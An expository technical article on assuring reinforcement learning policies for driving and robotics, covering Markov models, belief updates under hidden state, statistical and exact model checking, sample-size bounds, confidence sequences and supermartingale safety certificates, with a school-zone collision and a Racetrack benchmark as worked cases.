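# Assurance of reinforcement learning systems under partial observability and nondeterminism

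## What has to be assured: learned policies, randomness, nondeterminism and hidden state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its behavior to increase later rewards. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and driving. Assuring such a system means using evidence and argument to justify a claim that it is acceptably safe for a stated use.

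With ordinary software, some of that evidence comes from reading the code. A learned policy offers little to read, because its logic came from training rather than a programmer. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, add that most work on checking neural networks concerns single decisions, such as labelling one image. A driving system makes a long sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets next. Its surroundings are also partly random, partly controlled by other people, and partly hidden from it.

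### Learning from reward

A policy is the rule that maps what the system has observed to an action, or to a probability for each action. People can write policies by hand. For example, a common driving rule is to brake when the predicted time to a collision falls below a threshold, and this works well in simple traffic. But the person writing such rules has to foresee every situation, and *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason to learn a policy instead.

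In reinforcement learning the designer writes a reward. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, simulated an intersection where a car had to turn left past another car and a pedestrian. The car earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and it could choose among four accelerations, from braking at 4 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s². (A separate component ruled out the actions most likely to end in a collision.) The learning program kept an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrected the estimate:

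$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the situation that followed. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes a late reward worth less than an early one, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the gap between the program's estimate and the outcome. A run is one complete episode of the system acting in its environment. Over many runs the estimates for useful actions rise, and the finished policy takes the action with the highest Q. There are too many situations for a table, so a neural network computes Q and the same correction adjusts its weights. The network at this intersection was small, with four layers of 32 units. Its input was twelve numbers giving the position, speed and heading of the car, the other car and the pedestrian.

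This procedure does not limit how often the policy fails. A policy can earn a high average reward and still cause a collision in a traffic arrangement that was rare in training. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) state in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* that no guarantee follows from a high average reward. A designer can add a penalty for collisions, but training can still favor a policy that sometimes collides if it earns enough reward elsewhere. The method is nonetheless in commercial use. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains its driverless cars with rewards and penalties in a simulator.

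### Markov decision processes

An analyst needs a mathematical model of a policy's environment to calculate how often the policy fails. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that still matters.

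In a toy model with invented numbers, a car is waiting at a crossing and can observe everything around it. It has two actions. *Go* gets it safely across with probability 0.98 and causes a collision with probability 0.02. *Creep* gets it safely across with probability 0.3, leaves it waiting with probability 0.699, and causes a collision with probability 0.001. The model doesn't yet determine the probability of a collision, because it doesn't specify how the car chooses between the two actions.

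Under the fixed policy "always creep", no choices remain, so the model becomes a Markov chain, with only states and transition probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) calls this the chain induced by the policy. Let p be the probability of crossing safely from the waiting state. With probability 0.3 the car crosses safely at once, and with probability 0.699 it is still waiting and faces the same odds again, so p = 0.3 + 0.699p, which gives p = 0.3/0.301, about 0.997. For "always go", the probability is 0.98. The requirement to reach the far side without first entering a collision is a reach-avoid property.

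Serious models differ from this one mainly in size. Bouton and colleagues modelled one other car and one pedestrian, with positions in steps of 2 metres and speeds in steps of 2 m/s, and their model had about 23 million states.

### Four sources of variation at one crossing

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary report by federal accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one and hurried into the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car first detected her as she began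 to emerge from behind the SUV, and was travelling at under 6 mph when it hit her.

The car had to do more than brake quickly. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its own investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution, given the nearby school at drop-off time and the children around (*ODI Resume*, 2026). That question concerns the seconds before anyone came into view. Four things could have varied in those seconds, and each needs separate treatment.

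Some of the variation comes from chance in the environment. The same brake pressure, for example, does not always produce the same deceleration. This variation is stochastic, meaning that it is governed by probabilities, whether or not anyone knows them. In the toy model, the 0.02 attached to *go* represents it.

The policy may also be random. If the car chooses between *go* and *creep* with equal probability at each step, the equation becomes p = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.699p), so p is about 0.984. Designers randomise during training so that the program tries actions it currently rates as inferior, and some policies remain random after training. This randomness is easy to analyse because the policy specifies the probabilities, which can be included directly in the Markov chain.

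An outcome is nondeterministic when several results are possible and no probabilities are assigned to them. The driver of the SUV, for example, may hold still or pull away, and nobody knows how likely each is. A guarantee must therefore hold in both cases. If *go* succeeds with probability 0.98 when the driver holds still and 0.90 when the driver pulls away, the probability that can be guaranteed is 0.90. Averaging the two to get 0.94 would assume, without evidence, that the driver's choices are equally likely. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes how to model this as a stochastic game, in which the policy controls the moves in some states and an adversary controls them in the others.

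The modeller decides whether to treat a person's behaviour as stochastic or nondeterministic, and the choice is important. In their model of a left turn, Bouton and colleagues gave the pedestrian a speed of 1 m/s plus a random change of −1, 0 or +1, which made the probability of a collision computable. They warn that the result carries over to the real world only if the model is conservative. The fastest pedestrian in the model moves at 2 m/s, roughly a slow jog, which probably does not cover a child running across the road.

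The last source of variation is hidden state. The position of the girl behind the SUV was already fixed at that instant, with no chance or choice left in it, but it was missing from the car's sensor data.

### Hidden state and the belief update

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state is hidden from the policy, which receives only observations. It adds a set of observations and a function O(o | s), the probability of receiving observation o in state s. The policy can keep a belief, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given all actions and observations so far.

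Each new observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, applies the rule to a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle:

$$b'(s') = \frac{1}{c}\; O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The sum moves the old belief b forward by one step, O weights each state by how well it fits the new observation, and c is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

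Suppose that either nobody is at the crossing, a child is behind the SUV, or a child is in view. Each second, if nobody is there, a child arrives behind the SUV with probability 0.05. A child behind it steps into view with probability 0.3, and a child in view steps back with probability 0.2. These rates are invented. The detector's errors follow the simulation by Bouton and colleagues: it misses a visible person one time in ten, raises a false alarm one time in ten when nobody is visible, and never detects anyone behind an obstacle. One second passes and the detector reports nobody.

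| | Nobody there | Behind the SUV | In view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After one second, before the reading | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Probability of an empty reading | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product of the two rows above | 0.684 | 0.162 | 0.006 |
| New belief (divide by 0.852) | 0.803 | 0.190 | 0.007 |

The empty reading makes a child in view very unlikely. It is no evidence against a child behind the SUV, because the detector is as likely to give an empty reading with her there as on an empty street. The probability that she is there rises slightly, from 0.18 to 0.19, and further empty readings lower it only to about 0.17, where it settles. If the car's initial estimate is that the street is certainly empty, the probability rises to the same 0.17. Bouton and colleagues show a similar rise in the probability that another car is hidden behind an obstacle, which occurs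 because new cars appear at a constant rate in their simulation.

The belief support is the set of hidden states that are still possible, without their probabilities. After the empty reading, it still contains all three states because the detector sometimes misses people. If the detector never missed a visible person, the support would shrink to "nobody there" and "behind the SUV". Updating the support requires only a list of which moves and readings can happen, so it can be used when nobody trusts the probabilities. However, it treats a one-in-five danger and a one-in-a-million danger alike.

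The latest reading alone is a poor basis for action. With the same numbers, the probability that a child is present, hidden or in view, is 0.19 after the detector reports nobody twice in a row, but 0.31 after it reports somebody and then nobody. If the car may proceed only when that probability is below 0.25, it should go in the first case and wait in the second. A policy that uses only the latest reading cannot do both, because that reading is the same in each case. Badings and colleagues give a simpler example, in which two states look the same but call for opposite actions. A policy there needs either memory or randomness to be sure of eventually reaching its target.

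The best action may therefore depend on the whole history. The belief summarises that history without losing anything relevant, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many beliefs, and finding the best policy is undecidable in general. Thornton, and Bouton and colleagues, both used an approximation called QMDP, which scores actions as though the hidden state will be fully known at the next step. A car using QMDP therefore has no reason to edge forward just to see past the SUV. Bouton's group argue that a car heading for its goal will see past it anyway. That seems reasonable for this manoeuvre, but it would be a poor assumption in a task where the agent has to take a detour to look.

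Hidden state sometimes lowers the chance of winning a game very little. Volk and colleagues analyse a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. In one variant, somebody secretly removes fruit before play begins. Players who can see the trees win with probability 0.666 at best, compared with 0.660 for players who cannot.

Thornton simulated three driving controllers approaching a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle. The first knew the pedestrian's exact position and yielded. The second slowed down according to how much of the road its sensors could not cover, then returned to speed and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The third, a POMDP controller, slowed to about 2 m/s and got stuck behind the parked vehicle without hitting anyone. Thornton calls the results preliminary and attributes part of the trouble to a crude sensor model.

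### Forms of safety claim

Suppose a company wants to claim that its car is safe at this crossing. The claim can take several forms, which commit the company to very different things.

The strictest form is *always*, which means that no run reaches a collision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write it as a condition on every starting state in a given set and every later moment. It can be true only if collisions are impossible in the model. If a child may step out two metres ahead, any policy that ever passes the SUV at 17 mph violates it. Bouton and colleagues observe that under high uncertainty a hard constraint can leave the system with no permitted action. The claim is also false whether the probability of a collision is one in a billion or one in two. A car that never moves satisfies it, so people usually pair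 it with a target to reach.

A weaker form is *with probability at least p*. Bouton and colleagues give the example of G¬collision with a threshold of 0.99, where G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". This form doesn't specify how severe the failures are or when or where they occur. The allowed 1% could be spread evenly or could all fall on school mornings. It also matters whether the probability applies to one crossing or to many. If it is 0.99 per crossing, a car that makes a hundred independent crossings avoids collision in all of them with probability 0.37. A claim about single decisions is weaker still, because a policy can pass a check at every step and still fail over a long run as small errors accumulate, as Marzari and colleagues point out.

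It also matters which policies the probability covers. According to Volk and colleagues, the standard questions are whether the threshold holds for every policy or for at least one. Showing that it holds for every policy covers the learned one, but showing that it holds for at least one only establishes that a safe way of driving exists, which may not be the learned policy.

When p comes from a sample of runs, the claim becomes *with probability at least p, at confidence 1 − δ*. Here p describes how the car's runs turn out, and δ is the chance that the sample is misleading. "At least 0.99, with 95% confidence" means that the method would give a false bound at most one time in twenty. More runs allow a smaller δ, by an amount that depends on the method, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. If simulated pedestrians never run, a larger sample won't show how the car responds to one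 who does.

The remaining form is *for every model in a set*, and it answers part of that worry. Badings and colleagues separate aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the world itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which is missing knowledge that more data could supply. The rate at which children step out from behind parked cars is unknown in the epistemic sense. Instead of guessing 0.05 per second, an analyst can say that it lies between 0.02 and 0.10. An MDP with such ranges in place of exact probabilities is an interval MDP, and the claim becomes

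$$\min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \Pr\nolimits_M(\text{no collision}) \ge p$$

where 𝓜 is the set of all MDPs that fit the ranges.

Even small ranges of uncertainty in the probabilities can change the result a great deal. In the fruit game with a fair die, the best policy wins with probability 0.63. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the best guaranteed probability of winning fell to 0.43. With the most favourable die, the probability of winning rose to 0.80. The analysis doesn't show which model in the set is likely, so the guaranteed figure may be much too pessimistic. The guarantee also covers only the models in the set, so if every pedestrian in those models walks, it doesn't cover a child who runs.

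### Verification, validation and assurance

Software engineers distinguish verification, which here means computing that a policy meets a threshold in a model, from validation, which means finding out whether the threshold and the model were the right ones. *Requirements Validations and Verifications* (Laplante and Kassab, 2022) takes the distinction from Barry Boehm, who in 1984 defined verification as checking whether the builders are building the product right and validation as checking whether they are building the right product. At the crossing, verification would establish that the policy avoids collisions with probability 0.99 in the model. Validation would examine whether 0.99 is good enough outside a school and whether the model represents children's behaviour accurately.

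The terms "verification" and "validation" are used loosely. Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats them as a single process and says that the definitions still need work, while *Algorithms for Validation*, the textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, uses "validation" for a range of computational methods. Assurance includes both activities and the next step, in which somebody uses the results to argue for letting the car drive. That argument, written out with its evidence, is an assurance case.

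The evidence comes in five main kinds:

- Test runs, in simulation, on a closed course or on the road. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, review methods that search a simulator for failures without looking inside the system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) stresses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to what the car does. Statistical model checking turns simulated runs into an estimated probability with a stated error and confidence.
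- Model checking, the exhaustive computation of whether, or with what probability, a model satisfies a stated property. Storm, the program that Volk and colleagues describe, does this for MDPs, interval MDPs and, within limits, POMDPs.
- Proofs. Some concern the network alone, for instance that no sensor reading within a given range makes it choose "forward". Others use a certificate, a function over states whose checkable properties imply a safety bound for all runs.
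- Logs of real operation. At Waymo, software goes through the driving records and flags poor behaviour, which engineers then use for further training and testing.
- Runtime monitoring, in which a separate component watches the system while it operates. Waymo has an onboard layer that compares every planned path with physical limits and traffic law and steps in if a path would break them. A shield is a stricter device of this kind: it blocks any action from which safety could no longer be guaranteed.

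## A race car on a slippery track: estimating failure probability from simulated runs

Racetrack began as a pencil-and-paper game in which players draw a track on squared paper and steer a car from the start line to the goal line without hitting a wall. Researchers later made it a benchmark for planning and reinforcement learning because it is a very simplified form of driving that takes little computation to simulate. There is no traffic, and the controller always receives the car's exact position and speed. Of the four sources of variation at the school crossing, only chance in the environment remains, so Racetrack is convenient for testing how much can be established from simulated runs alone.

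### The rules of the game

Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020) describe the game as an MDP in *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. The state is the car's position (x, y) and its velocity in each direction. At every step the policy chooses an acceleration of −1, 0 or +1 in each direction, which gives nine possible accelerations. The road is wet, so with probability 0.1 the car slips and keeps its old velocity. Whether or not it slips, the car then moves in a straight line to its new position. It crashes if that line hits a wall or leaves the map, and it wins if it reaches the goal line before crashing.

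Suppose the car is in a corridor one cell wide, moving at 3 cells per step, with four free cells between it and a wall. If it brakes at every step and never slips, it moves two cells, then one, and stops with one cell to spare. A slip on either of the first two steps makes a crash unavoidable. One slip on the third step is harmless because the car can still stop in the spare cell. The probability of stopping in time is 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.802, so the probability of a crash is about 0.198.

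Gros and colleagues trained some networks to imitate a planner's optimal moves and others by reinforcement learning, then ran each network 10,000 times. The imitating networks picked the optimal acceleration more often in tests of single decisions but crashed more, so those tests alone would have favored the more dangerous networks. The fastest route passes very close to walls, where one imperfect move causes a crash, and the networks trained by reinforcement learning took longer routes that avoided those places.

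### Deep statistical model checking

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, proposed a way to measure how safely a trained network drives. An engineer trains the network in the usual way and separately models the game as an MDP in a formal language. A simulator then starts the car in some state and passes that state to the network, which returns an acceleration. The simulator draws the next state from the MDP's probabilities and repeats the process until the car crashes, reaches the goal or runs out of time. After many runs, the fraction that ended in a crash is the estimated crash probability.

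This works because the network fixes every choice, which leaves a Markov chain. Each starting state therefore has a single crash probability p, which the sample estimates. The simulator doesn't have to build the whole state space or access the network's weights. It does need a formal model that it can execute, which Mazouni and colleagues list as the method's main requirement.

The number of runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If n runs are independent and a fraction p̂ of them crash, then

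$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε is the error the analyst will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of a misleading sample, and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9% roughly doubles the number, to 38,005. Reducing the error to 0.001 at 95% confidence multiplies it by 100, to 1.84 million, because the number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the error. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger track needs no more runs, although each run may take longer.

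The formula allows for the worst case, in which about half the runs crash. Other statistical methods let the simulator stop sooner when nearly all runs end the same way. In the Racetrack experiments, barely trained networks almost always crashed and well-trained ones rarely did, so both took fewer runs to assess than half-trained ones. It also matters that the runs are independent. A hidden factor that persists from one run to the next breaks this independence, as the taxiway case will show.

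### Where the car crashed

The experiments allowed an estimation error of 0.01 at 95% confidence and limited each run to 10,000 steps. The slip probability was 0.2, higher than in the training study. The team started the car at rest in every cell of three tracks and colored each cell by its estimated result.

On the small track, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1, but it was higher at the left turn before the goal. On the large track and on a ring-shaped one, it was above 0.5 over substantial areas. Crashes were generally most likely when the car started far from the goal. The maps cover only cars starting from rest, so a cell that looks safe may still be dangerous for a car that enters it at speed.

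The 95% confidence level applies to each cell of the map separately, so as many as one cell in twenty may be off by more than 0.01. The large track has 990 cells, counting walls. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, an analyst can divide the 5% chance of error by 990, which raises the requirement from 18,445 runs per cell to 52,933, less than three times as many.

The team then raised the slip probability to 0.5 on the large track, where even a perfect driver would sometimes fail. To tell how much of the failure was due to the network and how much to the road, they used a model checker to compute the best achievable probability of reaching the goal from each cell. The network came close to that best probability only near the goal line.

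Some of the weaknesses were not visible during training. On the large track, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, while the probability of reaching the goal from one area near the start fell below 0.25. On the ring, a network trained only from the start line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive the upper part. The project's web page, also called *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, describes a follow-up in which training pauses at regular intervals, a statistical check locates the weak regions, and later training concentrates on them.

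### Failures too rare to sample

An error of 0.01 is small enough for a car that crashes in half its runs, but too large for checking a claim that fewer than one run in a thousand fails, because we couldn't tell 0.1% from 1%. For such claims, it is better to ask how many runs without a failure would be convincing.

If the true failure rate is q or higher, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

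$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q}$$

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the number of runs required is about three divided by the failure rate q. For q = 0.001, the exact number is 2,995. A test planned from the outset to tolerate one failure needs 4,742 runs.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Crash probability known to within 0.01 | 18,445 |
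| Crash probability known to within 0.001 | 1,844,440 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, no failures seen | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, one failure seen | 4,742 |
| Failure rate below one in a billion, no failures seen | about 3 billion |

Three billion physical tests of one minute each would take about 5,700 years. The Racetrack network needed at least a millisecond per decision, so three billion simulated runs of ten decisions each would take one processor about a year, and many processors can share the work. But the simulator would have to be accurate about events that happen once in a billion runs, and few people have data on those.

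Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a crash happens only if the car slips nine times in a row, which has probability 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. An analyst can raise the slip probability in the simulator to 0.5, so that the crash occurs about once in 512 runs, and then weight each observed crash by (0.1/0.5)⁹ to correct for the change. The corrected average is still one in a billion. But this requires knowing which chance events lead to failure, and with a learned policy, that is often what the analyst is trying to find out.

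### Testing the decisions that matter

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, choose their tests by calculation instead of by chance. They start from an MDP in which the policy's choices are all still open. For each state, a model checker computes the highest and the lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve. Their program then ranks the states by how much a single decision matters:

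$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,\,a'} \big[\, e_{\text{opt}}(s,a) - e_{\text{opt}}(s,a') \,\big]$$

Here e_opt(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of staying safe after taking action a in state s. In the corridor, with four free cells ahead and a speed of 3, this probability is 0.802 after braking and 0 after keeping the same speed, because no later braking can prevent the crash. The rank of that state is therefore 0.802. The rank of a state on a wide, empty straight would be close to zero.

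The program looks up what the policy does in the highest-ranked states, deletes the other actions there from the model, and repeats the computation. As it fixes more decisions, the highest and lowest probabilities move toward each other. Once the lowest probability in a state is above the required threshold, the policy is safe from that state, whatever it does in untested states. If the highest probability falls below the threshold, the policy is unsafe from that state.

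Model checking gives a proof, whereas sampling gives a confidence level. It can also handle rare failures because it calculates their probabilities instead of estimating them from runs. However, the proof holds only for the slip probability written into the model, and the model checker has to hold the whole state space in memory. Pranger and colleagues also offer a less demanding variant that groups similar states and tests only a fraction of each group, but it can miss unsafe decisions.

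### Choices without probabilities

So far, the only open choices have been the ones the network makes. Now suppose that somebody controls a sprinkler beside the corridor and decides before each step whether to turn it on, and we don't know how they decide. The car slips with probability 0.1 when the sprinkler is off and 0.5 when it is on.

To simulate a run, a program has to set the sprinkler somehow, but it has no distribution to sample from. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, point out that many tools implicitly choose uniformly at random. In the corridor, a uniform choice gives a slip probability of 0.3 at each step and a crash probability of 0.55. If the person always leaves the sprinkler on, the crash probability is 0.81. A simulation of 18,445 runs would estimate the 0.55 to within 0.01, and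 more runs would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 0.81.

Lightweight strategy sampling tries many strategies, which are complete rules for making the open choices, such as "on whenever the car is moving at 3". Storing these rules for a large model would take too much memory, so the method represents each one by a single integer, typically of 32 bits. When a run reaches a state with k options, the program combines the integer with the state, applies a hash function (a fixed scrambling procedure) to the result, and uses the remainder after division by k to select an option. The same integer always gives the same choice in the same state, so the program can repeat any strategy without storing its full rule.

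The program draws many integers at random and looks for the one that gives the worst result. *Digging for Decision Trees* (Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns, 2024) used this method to look for good truck schedules in an open-pit mine. Its program simulates every strategy a few times, discards the less promising half, doubles the number of runs for each of the rest, and repeats until one is left. A final batch of runs then gives an estimate for that strategy. The program also lets the modeller hide parts of the state from the strategies. In a safety test, hiding them could stop an imagined opponent from exploiting facts that a real person could not see.

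In the corridor, the sprinkler setting affects the outcome in only four states, so one strategy in sixteen is the worst possible. A sample of 100 strategies includes at least one of these with probability 0.998. If the worst case required thirty specific yes-or-no choices, a sample of 1,000 would include it with a probability of about one in a million. Budde and colleagues also warn that the method usually fails when many decisions must all be exactly right.

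Suppose the worst strategy in the sample has an estimated crash probability of 0.81, with an error of 0.01. The true worst case is then at least 0.80, at the stated confidence, but it could be much higher because the sample may have missed a worse strategy. D'Argenio and colleagues argue that this limit is fundamental for any method that relies only on samples from the model, since knowing the probability of drawing the worst strategy would require having practically solved the problem already. Strategy sampling can therefore disprove, but not prove, that the car is safe whatever the other person does.

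### Learning the probabilities from data

A bound on the other side requires a model that covers every choice. If nobody knows the model's probabilities, it is possible to estimate them. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, count how often each action in each state leads to each next state. They put a confidence interval around every estimated probability, dividing the total allowance for error among them. The result is an interval MDP, which the aircraft case takes up, and solving it gives an upper and a lower bound on the answer. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning within a stated error at a stated confidence.)

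Suppose engineers brake the car 1,000 times on the wet track and it slips 100 times. By Hoeffding's inequality, the slip probability is between 0.057 and 0.143 with 95% confidence. If this probability is the same everywhere, the crash probability in the corridor is between 0.11 and 0.28. The range is wide, even after 1,000 tests, because the car has to brake successfully several times in a row.

Counting observed transitions cannot show whether a transition that has never occurred is possible. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible at all and 0 if it isn't, and no finite run of tails can settle which is true. Ashok and colleagues therefore assume a known minimum for every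 nonzero transition probability. If that minimum is 0.01, 299 observations leave at most a 5% chance of having missed any particular transition. The assumption is reasonable for some engineered systems, but I would not expect anyone to know the minimum for pedestrian behaviour.

Ashok and colleagues' method also covers open choices because it solves the learned model for the worst case, but it first has to collect data on those choices. They assume that the tester can choose the opponent's actions or that the opponent plays fairly during testing. The method would fail against an opponent who behaves well only until testing ends.

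### Looking at the data more than once

Engineers rarely know how much data they will need, so they gather some, compute the bounds, and gather more if the bounds are too wide. This invalidates guarantees that hold only for a sample size fixed beforehand.

Extending a test after seeing its results can raise the chance of passing an unsafe car. Suppose a team plans 2,995 runs and will pass the car if none fail. If exactly one fails, the team extends the test to 4,742 runs, the number required when one failure is allowed. Either plan alone would pass a car with a true failure rate of 0.1% at most 5% of the time, but the combination passes it 7.6% of the time because the car gets a second chance. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the results can be checked an unlimited number of times, the usual kinds of confidence interval can be certain to exclude the true value at some point. They found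 that most earlier methods for learning MDPs had this flaw, which invalidated the methods' proofs. Ashok and colleagues had avoided it in theory by giving each successive check a smaller share of the allowed error, although their original code had a bug in this step.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that are all correct together:

$$\Pr\big(p \in C_t \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

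A confidence sequence's coverage guarantee holds for all numbers of observations t simultaneously, so a team can check the estimate after every observation and stop whenever it likes. An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee only for one t chosen in advance.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against a candidate value q for the slip probability. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Before each observation, the gambler predicts a slip with probability p̂, based on the earlier data. A slip multiplies the money by p̂/q, and no slip multiplies it by (1 − p̂)/(1 − q). If q is the true value, the expected multiplier is

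$$q\cdot\frac{\hat p}{q} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q} = 1$$

so the gambler can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the money ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. For 95% confidence the threshold is 20 units. The analyst discards every q against which the gambler has reached 20, and the values that remain form the interval. If q is wrong, the gambler's predictions are eventually better than q and the money grows.

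The data requirements are modest. Kueffner and colleagues compared twenty methods on standard MDP models and scored each by how many times more samples it needed, on average, than the best method for the same model. Their new test scored 1.3, and their corrected version of the 2019 method scored 50. The new test needs fewer samples partly because it bounds the final quantity of interest directly, without first estimating each transition probability.

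### Guarantees from sampled scenarios

Some systems have no model to learn from, or too many states to count. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses only runs labelled safe or unsafe to fit a boundary around the states from which the policy seems to behave safely. The boundary comes with a guarantee, at a stated confidence, that the probability of a violation is at most ε.

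The failure-free formula doesn't apply unchanged, because the boundary was fitted to the same runs that serve as evidence for it. For convex fitting problems, a standard result shows that each additional adjustable number increases the required number of runs by as much as tolerating one more failure would. For a violation rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, a boundary with one adjustable number needs 2,995 runs, one with two needs 4,742, and one with ten needs about 15,700.

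Prashant and Easwaran fit two boundaries, one strict and one more lenient. The states between them are doubtful. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, generates more doubtful states, and the policy trains on them to bring the two boundaries together. In experiments on standard simulated control tasks, this tightened the bounds much more than adding random disturbances or random actions did.

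Training changes the policy, however, so runs of the old policy are no longer evidence about the new one, and the guarantee must be based on fresh runs. These runs must also start in the states where the system will start in deployment. Runs from artificially generated, doubtful states help find and repair weaknesses, but they would distort an estimate of how often the system fails in use. Prashant and Easwaran assume that training runs are representative of deployment runs, and they call this assumption trivial. It is trivial for Racetrack, where the same program produces both, but a real car may meet a road more slippery than any it trained on.

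## A noisy robot in nine rooms: certificates that bound the risk over unlimited time

A simulated race on Racetrack ends within a fixed number of steps, so a program can record whether the car crashed. A robot that operates indefinitely is harder to test. However long a simulation runs, a robot that has been safe so far may fail later, and one that hasn't reached its target may never reach it. Model checking can handle unlimited time, but its usual form needs a finite list of states, and a robot's position varies continuously.

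A certificate avoids both problems. It assigns a number to every state, and if those numbers meet a few conditions, the probability of failure stays below a known bound in runs of any length. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained policies and certificates together for a simulated robot in a square, nine-room building 3 units wide. The robot starts near the middle of one corner room and has to reach the middle of the opposite corner room without entering a wall. The policy receives the robot's exact position. Each step covers about 0.1 units and includes random noise from a known distribution.

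### The conditions on a certificate

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. A casino gambler's money is an example: it may rise after any one bet, but on average it doesn't. The robot's certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale, a function V of the robot's position that behaves like this until the run succeeds or fails. To claim that the robot succeeds with probability at least p, set λ = 1/(1 − p), so that a 75% claim gives λ = 4. V must then meet four conditions:

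- Non-negativity: V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- Start: V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- Safety: V(x) ≥ λ in every unsafe state, here the walls.
- Expected decrease: in every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ λ, one step lowers V on average by at least some fixed ε > 0.

In symbols, the expected decrease is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[V(f(x,\pi(x),\omega))\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon$$

where π(x) is the policy's action, ω is the noise, and f gives the next state.

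Suppose we stop each run as soon as V reaches λ or the robot reaches its target, and let q be the probability that V reaches λ first. Because V never rises on average, its average at the stopping point is at most its starting value, which is at most 1. The runs that reached λ contribute at least qλ to that average, and the others contribute at least zero. So qλ ≤ 1, and q is at most 1/λ. This is the maximal inequality for non-negative supermartingales:

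$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{t \ge 0} X_t \ge \lambda\Big) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_0]}{\lambda}$$

It is also known as Ville's inequality, which limited the gambler's winnings in the Racetrack case. The robot can't enter a wall without V reaching λ, so it enters one with probability at most 1/λ, however many steps it takes.

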